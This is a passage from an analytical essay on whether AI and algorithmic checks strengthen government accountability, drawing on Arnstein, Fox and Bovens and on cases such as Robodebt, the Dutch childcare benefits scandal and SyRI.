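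The gains also don't necessarily go to people who had no voice before. The Scottish commissioner received 120 AI-generated appeals from two people in two months. Companies and lobbyists can also use AI, and they have lawyers to check what it writes.

### Watching ministers

Citizens also rely on legislators and journalists to monitor the government for them. A reporter could use a model to find which offices lose most often in 3,000 appeal rulings, then read those offices' cases herself. Team Mirai's Gikai app summarises bills before the Japanese parliament and answers questions about them. Schneier and Sanders report that it had 440,000 views in its first two days, and the ruling party has agreed to use the app, according to Schneier on Security.

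Ministers have the same technology and more staff. In July 2026 a cross-party group of Japanese lawmakers asked for AI to help with legislative research, as Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Lawmakers Propose AI Use for Diet Reform*. They wanted either access to Gennai, a platform the government's Digital Agency built for officials, or an independent system. By November, officials were using AI to draft ministers' replies to parliament, according to *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026).

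An independent system seems better for lawmakers than Gennai. If they used Gennai, the government they were investigating would control which records they could search and might be able to see what they searched for.

### When government answers with a machine

Writing a complaint used to take effort, which limited how many an office received. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) describes what happens when AI removes that limit and the people on the receiving end cannot keep up. They then turn to AI as well. Brazil's courts began using it to sort cases, only to face more cases filed with its help, according to Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*

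Whether citizens gain depends on how the office handles the extra work. Suppose a tribunal can hear 1,000 appeals a year and rules correctly on every one it hears. Before AI, it receives 1,000 appeals, of which 400 concern wrong decisions. With AI, it receives 3,000, of which 900 concern wrong decisions.

| What the tribunal does | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|
| Hears all 1,000 appeals, before AI | 400 |
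| Hears 1,000 of the 3,000 at random | 300 |
| Hears 1,000 that software selects, including 70% of the justified ones | 630 |
| Expands and hears all 3,000 | 900 |

If the tribunal chooses appeals at random, AI has made citizens worse off as a group, even though three times as many can appeal. Sorting by software improves on the old system if the software sends judges more than 400 of the 900 justified appeals. But if it sends them 70% of those appeals, 270 people with a good case never reach a judge. The tribunal could check for these errors by hearing a random sample of the appeals the software rejected.

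Who runs the software also matters. A benefits office that used it to sort appeals against its own decisions would have a reason to set aside the expensive ones.

Governments can also respond by restricting access. Scotland's commissioner may now limit one person to five live appeals in exceptional cases, which seems reasonable if two people can file 120 appeals. Australia's government went further in 2025, introducing a bill to tighten its freedom of information law and saying that AI bots were flooding the system. But Rintoul, in *Attorney-General’s department unable to produce evidence to ‘AI bots’ claims*, reports that officials could not produce evidence for this. Their best evidence, according to The Point's *Are freedom of information requests truly out of control* (2025), was one agency's impression that AI had written 20% of the requests for personal information it was handling.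 The bill passed the lower house but left the Senate's agenda in March 2026 without becoming law, according to Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025).

### When does more voice become more control?

People gain control when someone who can change a decision has to deal with what they say. An appeal to a tribunal meets this condition, but a suggestion to a chatbot usually doesn't. If AI makes appeals easier to file, the tribunal also needs enough staff to handle them, or the queue may just get longer.

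To control policy as well as individual decisions, people need to find out what others are asking for. Suppose 200 people receive a wrong tax bill each month and only 100 complain, until AI helps the rest to complain too. The other 100 would get their money back, but if the office answered every complaint privately, it could go on sending out 200 wrong bills a month. If it had to publish the complaints with the names removed, a charity could use AI to search them, find the common fault and take it to Parliament. MPs who could question the minister and cut the office's budget would then have both the evidence and the power to make the office fix the fault.

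Citizens also need ways to penalise officials who choose not to act. Elections do this for some issues, and courts and organised campaigns do it for others. But campaigns may put less pressure on officials if AI makes them easy to run. A politician who receives 10,000 letters may worry about losing 10,000 votes if each letter took an hour to write, but not if software wrote them all in a minute. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) raises a related worry that AI could make referendums and other votes started by citizens cheaper and more frequent, while weakening the civic groups that used to organise them. Campaigners may therefore have to show their support in ways that still take effort, such as turning up at a councillor's meeting.

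## How can a real gain in accountability be told from a simulated one?

Meetings, reports and complaint forms are simulated accountability, or accountability theatre, when they look like accountability but cannot change what government does. Simulated accountability can be hard to recognise because forums with real power also hold meetings, publish reports and take complaints.

### Arnstein's ladder

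Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods in American cities. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result:

1. Manipulation: officials put people on powerless committees to win their support.
2. Therapy: officials treat people's complaints as a personal problem to cure.
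3. Informing: officials tell people what will happen, and nobody can negotiate.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions and promise nothing.
5. Placation: a few citizens get seats, but officials can outvote or overrule them.
6. Partnership: citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions.
7. Delegated power: citizens have most of the say over a programme.
8. Citizen control: citizens run it.

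She called the first two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

In New Haven, Connecticut, officials drew up a grant proposal and then called a large meeting about it. They asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which one observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners changed their plan after consulting residents. They had wanted to teach poor residents to be better shoppers because local shops overcharged, but residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up new credit institutions instead. The residents succeeded because the planners were willing to listen, and nothing in Arnstein's account suggests that the residents could have insisted on the change.

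Philadelphia residents had more power. They threatened to protest against the city's application for Model Cities money, and the city let them rewrite the section on participation. They got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to hold up any plan until the city settled its differences with them. The elected city council could still overrule them.

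Arnstein's ladder measures who makes decisions, which is not quite the same as who has to answer for them. If residents reach the top rung and run a health centre, its patients will still need a way to hold those residents to account. Arnstein took seriously the objection that new leaders might be as opportunistic as the old ones. She also admitted that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs.

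### Voice and teeth

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), Jonathan Fox called accountability "soft" if officials only have to give answers and "hard" if consequences may follow. He also distinguished "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution actually behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which doesn't. An agency that publishes its average reply time but not its error rate is providing opaque transparency.

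*Social Accountability* (Fox, 2015) drew mainly on 25 quantitative evaluations of schemes in which citizens monitor public services, complain about them or help to set budgets, and found mixed results. Fox thought that many of the schemes that failed were "tactical", meaning that they gave local people information and relied on them to put pressure on officials. The more promising schemes were "strategic". They combined several measures, made it safer for people to act together, and improved the government's ability to respond, which Fox called the "teeth" that citizens' "voice" needs.

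In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, for example, researchers and a civil society group gave parents information about children's schooling and told them about the village education committees. Parents came to the meetings but got no more involved in the public schools. Each committee consisted of the head teacher, the head of the village government and three parents whom local officials had chosen. A quarter of those parents denied being members, and 92% of villagers did not know the committee existed.

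A trial in Uganda went much better. Villagers learned how their clinic's staff were performing, met with them, and agreed on specific improvements. Villagers also elected new members to more than a third of the local oversight committees, which had been ineffective. Fox reports that infant mortality fell by 33% and use of outpatient services rose by 20%.

In another Indian trial, officials ignored most poor people who applied for a food ration card. Applicants who also filed an official request for information about their application consistently got the card, and only bribery was as effective. India's information law allows small fines for officials who don't comply, and the researchers suspected that officials also feared for their promotions.

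Benjamin Olken, who ran the Indonesian experiment on village votes, also studied theft from road projects there. Community monitoring by itself had little effect. Central government audits reduced estimated losses from 24% to 16%, although they rarely led to official penalties. Fox thinks the audits worked mainly because village officials expected their neighbours to hear the findings.

These cases support Fox's view but don't prove it. He sorted the trials into tactical and strategic after the results were known, and the trials differed in many other ways. He also defined "teeth" broadly, as the state's capacity to respond to voice through reforms as well as punishments. The Ugandan clinics seem to have responded to social approval and disapproval rather than formal sanctions. With a definition this broad, it may be hard to tell whether a scheme has teeth until it has worked. Fox was writing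 in 2015, and later trials could change these conclusions.

### Judging a forum

*Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) offers a more systematic method, which judges each of the three parts of accountability (information, debate and consequences) from three perspectives. From the democratic perspective, elected representatives should be able to make officials follow their wishes. From the constitutional perspective, the forum should expose and deter abuses of power. From the learning perspective, officials should get useful feedback and act on it.

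They tried the method on the oversight boards of eight Dutch public agencies:

| | Democratic control | Preventing abuse | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Slight | Slight | Yes |
| Debate | No | No | Yes |
| Consequences | No | Hardly any | Yes |

The boards were friendly advisers. Managers told them about plans early and valued their comments, and when an agency clashed with its minister, the board usually took the agency's side. In 2004 the social security agency's spending on a new head office caused a scandal, and its director had to leave. The board had approved general guidelines for the move but had not checked whether managers followed them, even though such boards have strong powers to investigate.

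### Seven tests

Seven tests follow from this work, though none of these authors proposed this exact list. "The body" means whichever office or agency has to answer.

| Test | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the forum independent of the body it judges? | Members keep their posts and budget after an unwelcome finding | The body chooses the members or can dismiss them |
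| Does it get information that the body did not select? | It can demand original records or inspect without notice, and does | It sees only the body's own summaries |
| Must the body give reasons? | The reasons address the particular complaint, and the forum can reject them | People get a standard letter, or silence |
| Can the forum impose consequences? | Its orders bind the body, or someone else regularly enforces them | The body can ignore it at no cost |
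| Can it change the aim or rule, and not only one case? | A ruling or vote has changed later decisions | The next person meets the same rule |
| Can people use it together? | People can find one another and bring a joint complaint | Each person gets a private answer |
| Has it ever forced government to do something it resisted? | Government opposed a change and then made it because of the forum | Every success is something government already wanted |

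Formal independence is not enough to show a real gain in accountability. A minister appointed the Dutch board members, so they did not owe their posts to the agency's managers, but they still sided with the managers in a dispute. Their conduct was better evidence of accountability than the appointment procedure.

People also need help to understand the information they get. At a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents discussed a plan for six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the plan put four of them in the white area. When black residents objected, a city official gave a long technical explanation about costs and available land. Most residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed, but the residents apparently had no expert of their own to tell them so.

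A reason is useful only if someone can dispute it. A claimant can do little with a letter that says only "you do not meet the criteria". But if the letter says that she earned £2,400 in May, she can produce a payslip showing that she earned £1,400.

Arnstein describes a Pennsylvania case in which a local agency responded to a complaint without examining the rule or practice behind it. A hospital doctor told a father to take his seriously ill baby home and feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. The father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency. The board invited him to childcare classes and promised that someone would call the hospital's director. It did not investigate what the hospital should change to prevent another death.

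Fox distinguishes adding up people's voices from representing them. Complaints that have been counted are still individual complaints, and a satisfaction survey adds up individual answers to questions that officials wrote. To negotiate, people need an organisation that can send someone to bargain for them, and they need to be able to replace her if she bargains badly.

The last test is demanding because it excludes changes that officials would have made anyway. Arnstein reports that only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents. In all but one of those cities, residents had to demand it angrily. This is good evidence that residents could make city governments give way, but not that their neighbourhoods improved as a result.

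Identifying a gain requires applying the tests both before and after a reform. Suppose an agency replaces its appeal tribunal with a review by its own staff and an online assistant that explains every decision within a minute. Claimants would get reasons faster, but they would lose an independent forum that could overrule the agency. The reform would improve service quality but weaken accountability.

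Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, set a similar condition for AI that helps citizens take part in politics. They argue that such AI strengthens democracy only if the process is inclusive, transparent, open to challenge and connected to institutions. Their framework is conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it empirically.

### 800 corrections and 19,200 mistakes

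Individual appeals can pass several of these tests and still leave most mistakes uncorrected. An agency's software might make 1,000,000 benefit decisions a year and get 20,000 wrong. If 5% of the people wronged appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 800 errors and leaves 19,200 in place.

Each hearing may be fair. The agency can truthfully say that it gets 98% of decisions right and that four out of five wronged people who appeal win. But the appeals have raised the share of correct decisions only from 98% to 98.08%.

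Now suppose that 12,000 of the errors have the same cause. When someone receives a one-off payment, such as holiday pay, the software treats it as a monthly payment. One claimant wins a ruling that the agency must stop doing this and reopen every case in which it did. People continue to appeal against the other 8,000 errors at the same rate and win as often as before.

| | Individual appeals only | Ruling that reopens similar cases |
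|---|---|---|
| Errors in the year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Corrected by reopening cases | 0 | 12,000 |
| Corrected by other appeals | 800 | 320 |
| Errors that stand | 19,200 | 7,680 |

Individual appeals would correct as many errors only if 77% of the people wronged appealed, instead of 5%. The ruling also prevents errors in later years, because the agency stops making that mistake. If nothing else changes, the agency will make 8,000 errors next year instead of 20,000.

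The agency might find only half of the 12,000 cases, so someone outside it should check a sample of those it did not reopen. The agency needs a right of appeal too, because if the tribunal misunderstood the law, its ruling could turn thousands of correct decisions into wrong ones.

An agency that wanted to keep its software could concede every strong appeal just before the hearing. Those claimants would get their money, but the tribunal would never rule on how the software treats holiday pay. A high success rate on appeal can therefore be a warning sign, especially if people keep winning because of the same mistake.

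### More paperwork, less judgement

Many officials complain that they already have to explain themselves too often. Bovens and colleagues describe an "accountability overload", in which forums take up extraordinary amounts of officials' time, apply contradictory standards, expect far more than comparable bodies achieve, or encourage officials to game the measures. Waiting-time targets encouraged such gaming in some English hospitals.

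The requirement to give reasons could easily take too much time. If staff spent ten minutes writing reasons for each of the agency's 1,000,000 decisions, they would need about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. Most of those reasons would explain decisions that nobody disputes. The agency could save much of this time by giving a short reason for each refusal and a full one when somebody objects.

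Heidelberg once tried to connect accountability more closely with democracy, but in *Reconsidering the Good of Improving Accountability* he argues that its modern form strengthens bureaucracy instead. He contrasts it with responsibility. A parent who says "raising my children is my responsibility" has to use her judgement, and may have to act against her own standards and then answer for it. An official whom others hold to account has to carry out prescribed tasks. Her superiors treat each mistake as a reason to design the tasks more thoroughly, until ideally she has no decisions left to make. In Heidelberg's view, this gives experts more power over the public.

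This describes much upward accountability well. The Chinese petition receptionist who resolved to be "cold and neutral" had learned to protect herself instead of using her judgement. Heidelberg's argument also applies to software, which can follow a rule without any judgement, as the imaginary road-repair system did when it neglected the quiet district.

But the residents of that district would need a forum that could make the council defend the rule, and Heidelberg's argument gives them no reason to do without one. He doubts that accountability allows a meaningful discussion between experts and the public, but the Philadelphia residents had such a discussion after they threatened to protest, and they replaced the city's condescending description of their neighbourhood with their own. Heidelberg's criticism is strongest against forums that only check whether officials followed the rule.

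### Powers that nobody uses

As in the sanctioning model, a forum may never have forced the government to do anything because the government always gives way first. The Indonesian audits, for example, worked even though they led to few penalties.

When a forum has never won a dispute with the government, its record is easier to interpret if it has had some disputes. Suppose an effective forum would win half of its disputes. It would then have about a one in a thousand chance of losing ten out of ten. If a forum has had no disputes, its lack of wins is not evidence either way.

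Investigators can then look for signs that officials act differently because they expect to be challenged. Ministers may have withdrawn a plan when a committee announced an inquiry, or lawyers may have told an agency to change its software before anyone sued. Service may also have deteriorated after a forum lost its powers. But a body that does nothing can use deterrence as an excuse, so its defenders should at least be able to say who would use its power and what the government would lose if they did.

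### When the tests conflict

Doing well on one test may make a forum do worse on another. Dutch managers were open with their boards partly because they felt safe with them. They might have said much less to a board that published every mistake. Bovens and colleagues see a general tension between deterring abuse, which requires officials to fear the forum, and learning, which requires them to be able to admit mistakes.

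Independence can also conflict with the power to change a rule. A court may be very independent but still have to apply a benefit rule as parliament wrote it. Parliament can rewrite the rule, but the governing party often has a majority there and may not want to embarrass its own ministers. If a court can strike down the rule, it gains power over policy, but voters may lose some of their own, because they did not choose the judges and cannot remove them.

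Letting people act together may conflict with privacy. If an agency published the names of everyone it had wrongly refused a disability benefit, they could find one another, but their neighbours would also learn that they had applied. The agency could instead pass on a message from a campaign group and let each person decide whether to reply.

These conflicts would make a score out of seven misleading. Bovens and colleagues likewise say that their method cannot produce a final verdict, because the result depends on how much weight the assessor gives each perspective. No single forum has to pass every test if citizens can use several together. An auditor might find the holiday-pay error, a court might reopen the 12,000 cases, and parliament might change the rule. But if none of them can make the agency act, adding another forum that only asks questions will not help.

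## Which checks on government algorithms have corrected anything?

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used software to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Some of them appealed to a tribunal and won. These appeals corrected a few hundred mistakes but left the rest in place, and the government kept making the same kind of demand to others. Two Dutch systems from the same period failed in other ways, and different forums stopped them.

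### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging turned this into A$1,000 every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming. If she couldn't explain the difference, perhaps because she no longer had her payslips, the department decided she owed a debt.

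In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Beach (2026) said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that it took A$11,500 from the bank account of a Melbourne mother who had already agreed to a payment plan. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

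The government's own lawyers were the first to find the fault, warning in late 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

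The tribunal began ruling against averaging in 2016. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. A later royal commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, according to a speech by the Labor minister Bill Shorten in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government did not appeal against these decisions or change the policy.

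In *Unraveling Robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2023), Carney explains why this worked. The tribunal's first level heard cases in private, but an appeal to the second level would have made the rulings public. He calculates that only 0.05% of the debts reached the tribunal, so the rest would have stood even if everyone who appealed had won.

The government also tried to keep the question out of the courts. In May 2019 it cancelled the debt in the first test case shortly before the hearing, so the judge had nothing to decide. It cancelled the debt in the second case too, but refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken, and the case went ahead. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and the court held the second debt invalid. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a judge who said in 2021 that the government could have avoided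 the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them.

Correction therefore took about five years from the first legal warning and two years and eight months from Carney's first decision. During that time, in May 2019, Australians re-elected the government responsible. Three years later they replaced it with a Labor government that had promised a royal commission, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Both elections were about many other things, but the second had a large effect on the victims because the commission published thousands of documents, including many their lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to reopen a 2021 settlement of A$112 million, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of this, according to AAP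 News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

Few officials bore any consequences. The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports serious corrupt conduct by two civil servants and none by the other four. One of the two had misled another department while it prepared the cabinet proposal. The other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, so the Ombudsman's investigation of the scheme relied partly on false information from the people under investigation. The anti-corruption body referred neither of them to prosecutors because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions.

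### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later show that they paid their share of the cost. For years, the tax office reclaimed the entire benefit over small failures. A family that had received €12,000 and could not prove it had paid a €500 contribution might have to return the whole €12,000. From 2013, a self-learning model also scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications. The model influenced whom they investigated, but the all-or-nothing rule caused much of the damage. With a fairer model, officials would have selected families more fairly, but the rule would still have ruined families.

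The government has recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented some of them, was among the first outsiders to see a pattern. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on about 230 families and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax office, wrote a memo that year saying the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it.

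Individual appeals failed here for a different reason than in Australia. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so parents who challenged it generally lost. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019, which changed the rule for other families as well. By then two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had spent years asking for documents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had published what they found. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later, more than three years after the ombudsman's report.

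Several politicians lost their positions, but prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against tax officials. The data protection regulator fined the tax office, so one part of the state paid another. Parliament had forced the cabinet out, but at the election in March 2021, voters gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party one more seat than before, and he formed the next government. Leijten's party lost seats. Omtzigt won more than 340,000 personal votes, and his new party took 20 seats in 2023, then lost them all in 2025.

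### SyRI

Dutch authorities used System Risk Indication, or SyRI, in poor neighbourhoods to combine records about work, tax, housing, debts and benefits and flag people who might be committing fraud. The privacy regulator had criticised the plan before it became law in 2014. The law did not require the government to tell residents that the software had checked their records, so the number of people affected is unclear and hardly anyone could appeal.

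In 2018, a group of civil rights organisations, a trade union and two well-known writers sued over the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that flagged people as fraud risks. Because they challenged the whole law, no individual had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged them. The government would not disclose the risk model, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. No minister resigned over SyRI, and it was hardly an election issue. Parliament later passed a wider law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

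In all three cases, government lawyers or official advisers raised objections years before the system ended. Better information alone would not have been enough, because officials already had some and carried on.

### Registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems a government uses, with their purpose, their data and someone to contact. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens cannot control systems they don't know about, so some disclosure is necessary. He adds that few people can use such detailed information without charities, journalists and other organisations that can read the entries and act on them.

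Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. The Dutch register was larger but voluntary. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024 and found 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register.

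Neither register has a well-known case in which an entry forced a government to drop a system. An honest entry on Robodebt might have alerted welfare lawyers when the scheme began in 2015, but the government kept the scheme going for three years after the criticism became public. A register could have brought that criticism forward by only a year or so.

### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, officials describe the possible harms of a system before they use it and say how they will reduce them. The assessment comes early enough to change a system's aims, but the department that wants the system usually writes it. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that officials had not assessed the risks of more than half the AI systems in its survey. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt was something like an impact assessment, but officials left the unfavourable part out of the cabinet proposal.

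Testing led Amsterdam to abandon a model in 2023 that it had built to select welfare applications for investigation. A bias test showed that the first version wrongly flagged migrants too often. Engineers corrected this, but in a live trial the model wrongly flagged other groups more often instead, and it worked no better than the city's caseworkers. The testing worked because politicians were willing to accept a bad result. The city also consulted a council of benefit recipients, who opposed the model, but nothing in this case suggests that they could have stopped it if the politicians had wanted to keep it.

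### Human review

Many governments promise that a person will check an algorithm's output before it affects anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They often miss a system's mistakes and may override it when it is right. Green thinks the promise can make things worse by reassuring the public about a flawed system and shifting the blame to a junior reviewer. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that its human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

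Later evidence is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands that found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful.

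In Allegheny County, screeners could depart from the child welfare tool's score, and one study found that their mistrust of the tool had reduced the racial disparities in its recommendations. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) describes a report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, on the software that sets the level of home care for older Australians. According to the report, the software often underestimates what people need, and the officials who assess them, unlike the Allegheny screeners, are not allowed to correct a wrong result.

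The home-care tool also bears on whether Australia has learned from Robodebt. Carney thinks the government's acceptance of nearly all the royal commission's recommendations guarantees that nothing like Robodebt can happen again. But the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day. A bill that has been before parliament since September 2026 would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review.

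### Audits and inquiries

An outside auditor can examine a system's records and measure mistakes that no single user would notice, but its findings matter most when somebody else is ready to act on them. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, and only three met its basic requirements.

The Dutch student finance agency used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming that they lived away from their parents. In 2023 journalists reported that the agency disproportionately accused students from migrant families, which led the minister to suspend the profile. An outside audit confirmed indirect discrimination the following year, making it hard for the government to deny that it owed students money. The government then apologised and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 of them.

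New York City's task force on automated decision systems shows how little experts can do without access to information. The city set it up in 2018 to recommend rules for these systems, software that helped agencies with tasks such as assigning school places. An earlier version of the law creating it would have made agencies publish their source code, but the final version did not even require them to give the task force information. Members complained that the city never gave them a list of its systems. Their November 2019 report made general recommendations, including a new office to coordinate policy, but did not evaluate the systems in use. The Australian royal commission, by contrast, could compel people to testify and produce documents.

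### Rights to explanation

European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions. Compliance is hard to measure, because a useless explanation comes to light only if the recipient complains. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about an Austrian credit score, that a company cannot satisfy this duty by handing over a complicated formula. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data about her would have changed the result.

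This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, an immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have received her permit with £2,000 more in the bank. It is easy to follow, and the office doesn't have to reveal how its model works. The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that such an explanation may help the applicant get what she wants. Her objection is that it also gives the state more power over the applicant:

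1. She learns one way to get a better result, but not why the rule exists or whether the model is reliable, so she has to take the advice on trust.
2. Many different changes might have reversed the decision, and whoever chooses which ones to mention can influence what she does next.
3. If she badly needs the result, she has little choice but to follow the advice.

Pamuk imagines a child protection system that generates advice on what parents must do to keep their child, such as move house or get psychiatric treatment. Human officials also give such advice, but parents can argue with them and ask why the house matters. Each parent who complies makes the model's pattern look more accurate, which makes the model harder to reform.

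Robodebt fits her argument well, although it used simple arithmetic. The department told people they could avoid a debt by explaining the difference in their income. That was useful to people who had kept their payslips, but the department was treating the problem as a gap in their records when the fault was in the government's method.

Pamuk considers full transparency about the model as an alternative. Engineers can build a simpler model that approximates a complicated one and shows which factors mattered most. But the approximation may leave out something important, and most people cannot interpret it. They have to rely on experts, who often work for the companies that built the system and whom voters cannot remove. Allegheny County published a great deal about its child welfare tool, and researchers who used the information reached conflicting conclusions about racial bias. Pamuk says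 no public forum has settled the dispute.

Pamuk would make officials publicly justify the system as a whole, including what it is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge the answers by political standards, such as their own idea of fairness, and not only by whether the system is legal. Her approach draws on Waldron's agent accountability. A student who loses her American visa because software flagged her social media posts might learn from a counterfactual which phrases to avoid. Under Pamuk's proposal, the government would have to explain how it defines support for terrorism and how many wrongly cancelled visas it will accept to catch one real supporter.

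Pamuk's most successful case is the formula that replaced cancelled A-level exams in England in 2020. It used each school's past results, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, with good students at large state schools affected most. Pamuk identifies no law that the formula broke, but students protested and the government withdrew the grades within four days. The head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department left their posts. Pamuk credits the government's explanation of its aims for the reversal, because it let people trace the unfair pattern to particular choices. The explanation probably helped, but hundreds of thousands of students also got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Robodebt letters arrived separately over four years, and many recipients were ashamed to discuss them.

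Political standards may also fail people the majority dislikes. Morrison said publicly that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and many voters presumably approved. Robodebt might have lasted longer if the only test had been whether the public accepted its aims. A court stopped it by applying a law that didn't depend on the popularity of welfare recipients. Pamuk says her proposal should supplement the courts, and Robodebt is a strong reason to keep both.

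People have sometimes used legal rights to an explanation to change a system. In Houston, Texas, the school district used secret software to score teachers and dismissed some who scored badly. Their union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. An individual applicant who is refused without explanation usually has no union to pay for a case, as the teachers did, and no contract that creates a legally protected interest.

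### What European law requires so far

The EU's AI Act will make several of these checks compulsory for public bodies that use high-risk AI, including many systems that help decide who gets benefits. These bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system, and assign trained staff to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A benefits office in late 2026 therefore has to obey data protection and equality law, but not yet the Act's high-risk rules.

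The Act might not have covered Robodebt in any case. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's method of dividing a year's income by 26 would probably be excluded.

### The checks against the tests

The table rates each check against the seven tests of real accountability. The ratings are judgements about how each check usually works, and "through others" means that the check depends on a court, parliament or minister to act.

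| Check | Independent? | Gets information officials did not select? | Must officials give reasons? | Can it impose consequences? | Can it change the rule? | Can people use it together? | Has it forced a change officials resisted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No well-known case |
| Impact assessment | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Yes, before launch | Sometimes | No; Amsterdam stopped by choice |
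| Human review | No | Sometimes | Partly | In one case at a time | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | Yes, with legal access | Yes | Through others | Through others | Rarely | Partly, in Dutch student finance |
| Right to explanation | Through others | Rarely | Yes | Through others | Through others | Rarely | Yes, in Houston |
| Individual appeal | Yes | Partly | Yes | In one case at a time | Rarely | Rarely | Not in Robodebt's tribunal |
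| Court case against the whole system | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, SyRI |
| Inquiry with legal powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through others | Through others | Partly | Yes, larger Robodebt compensation |
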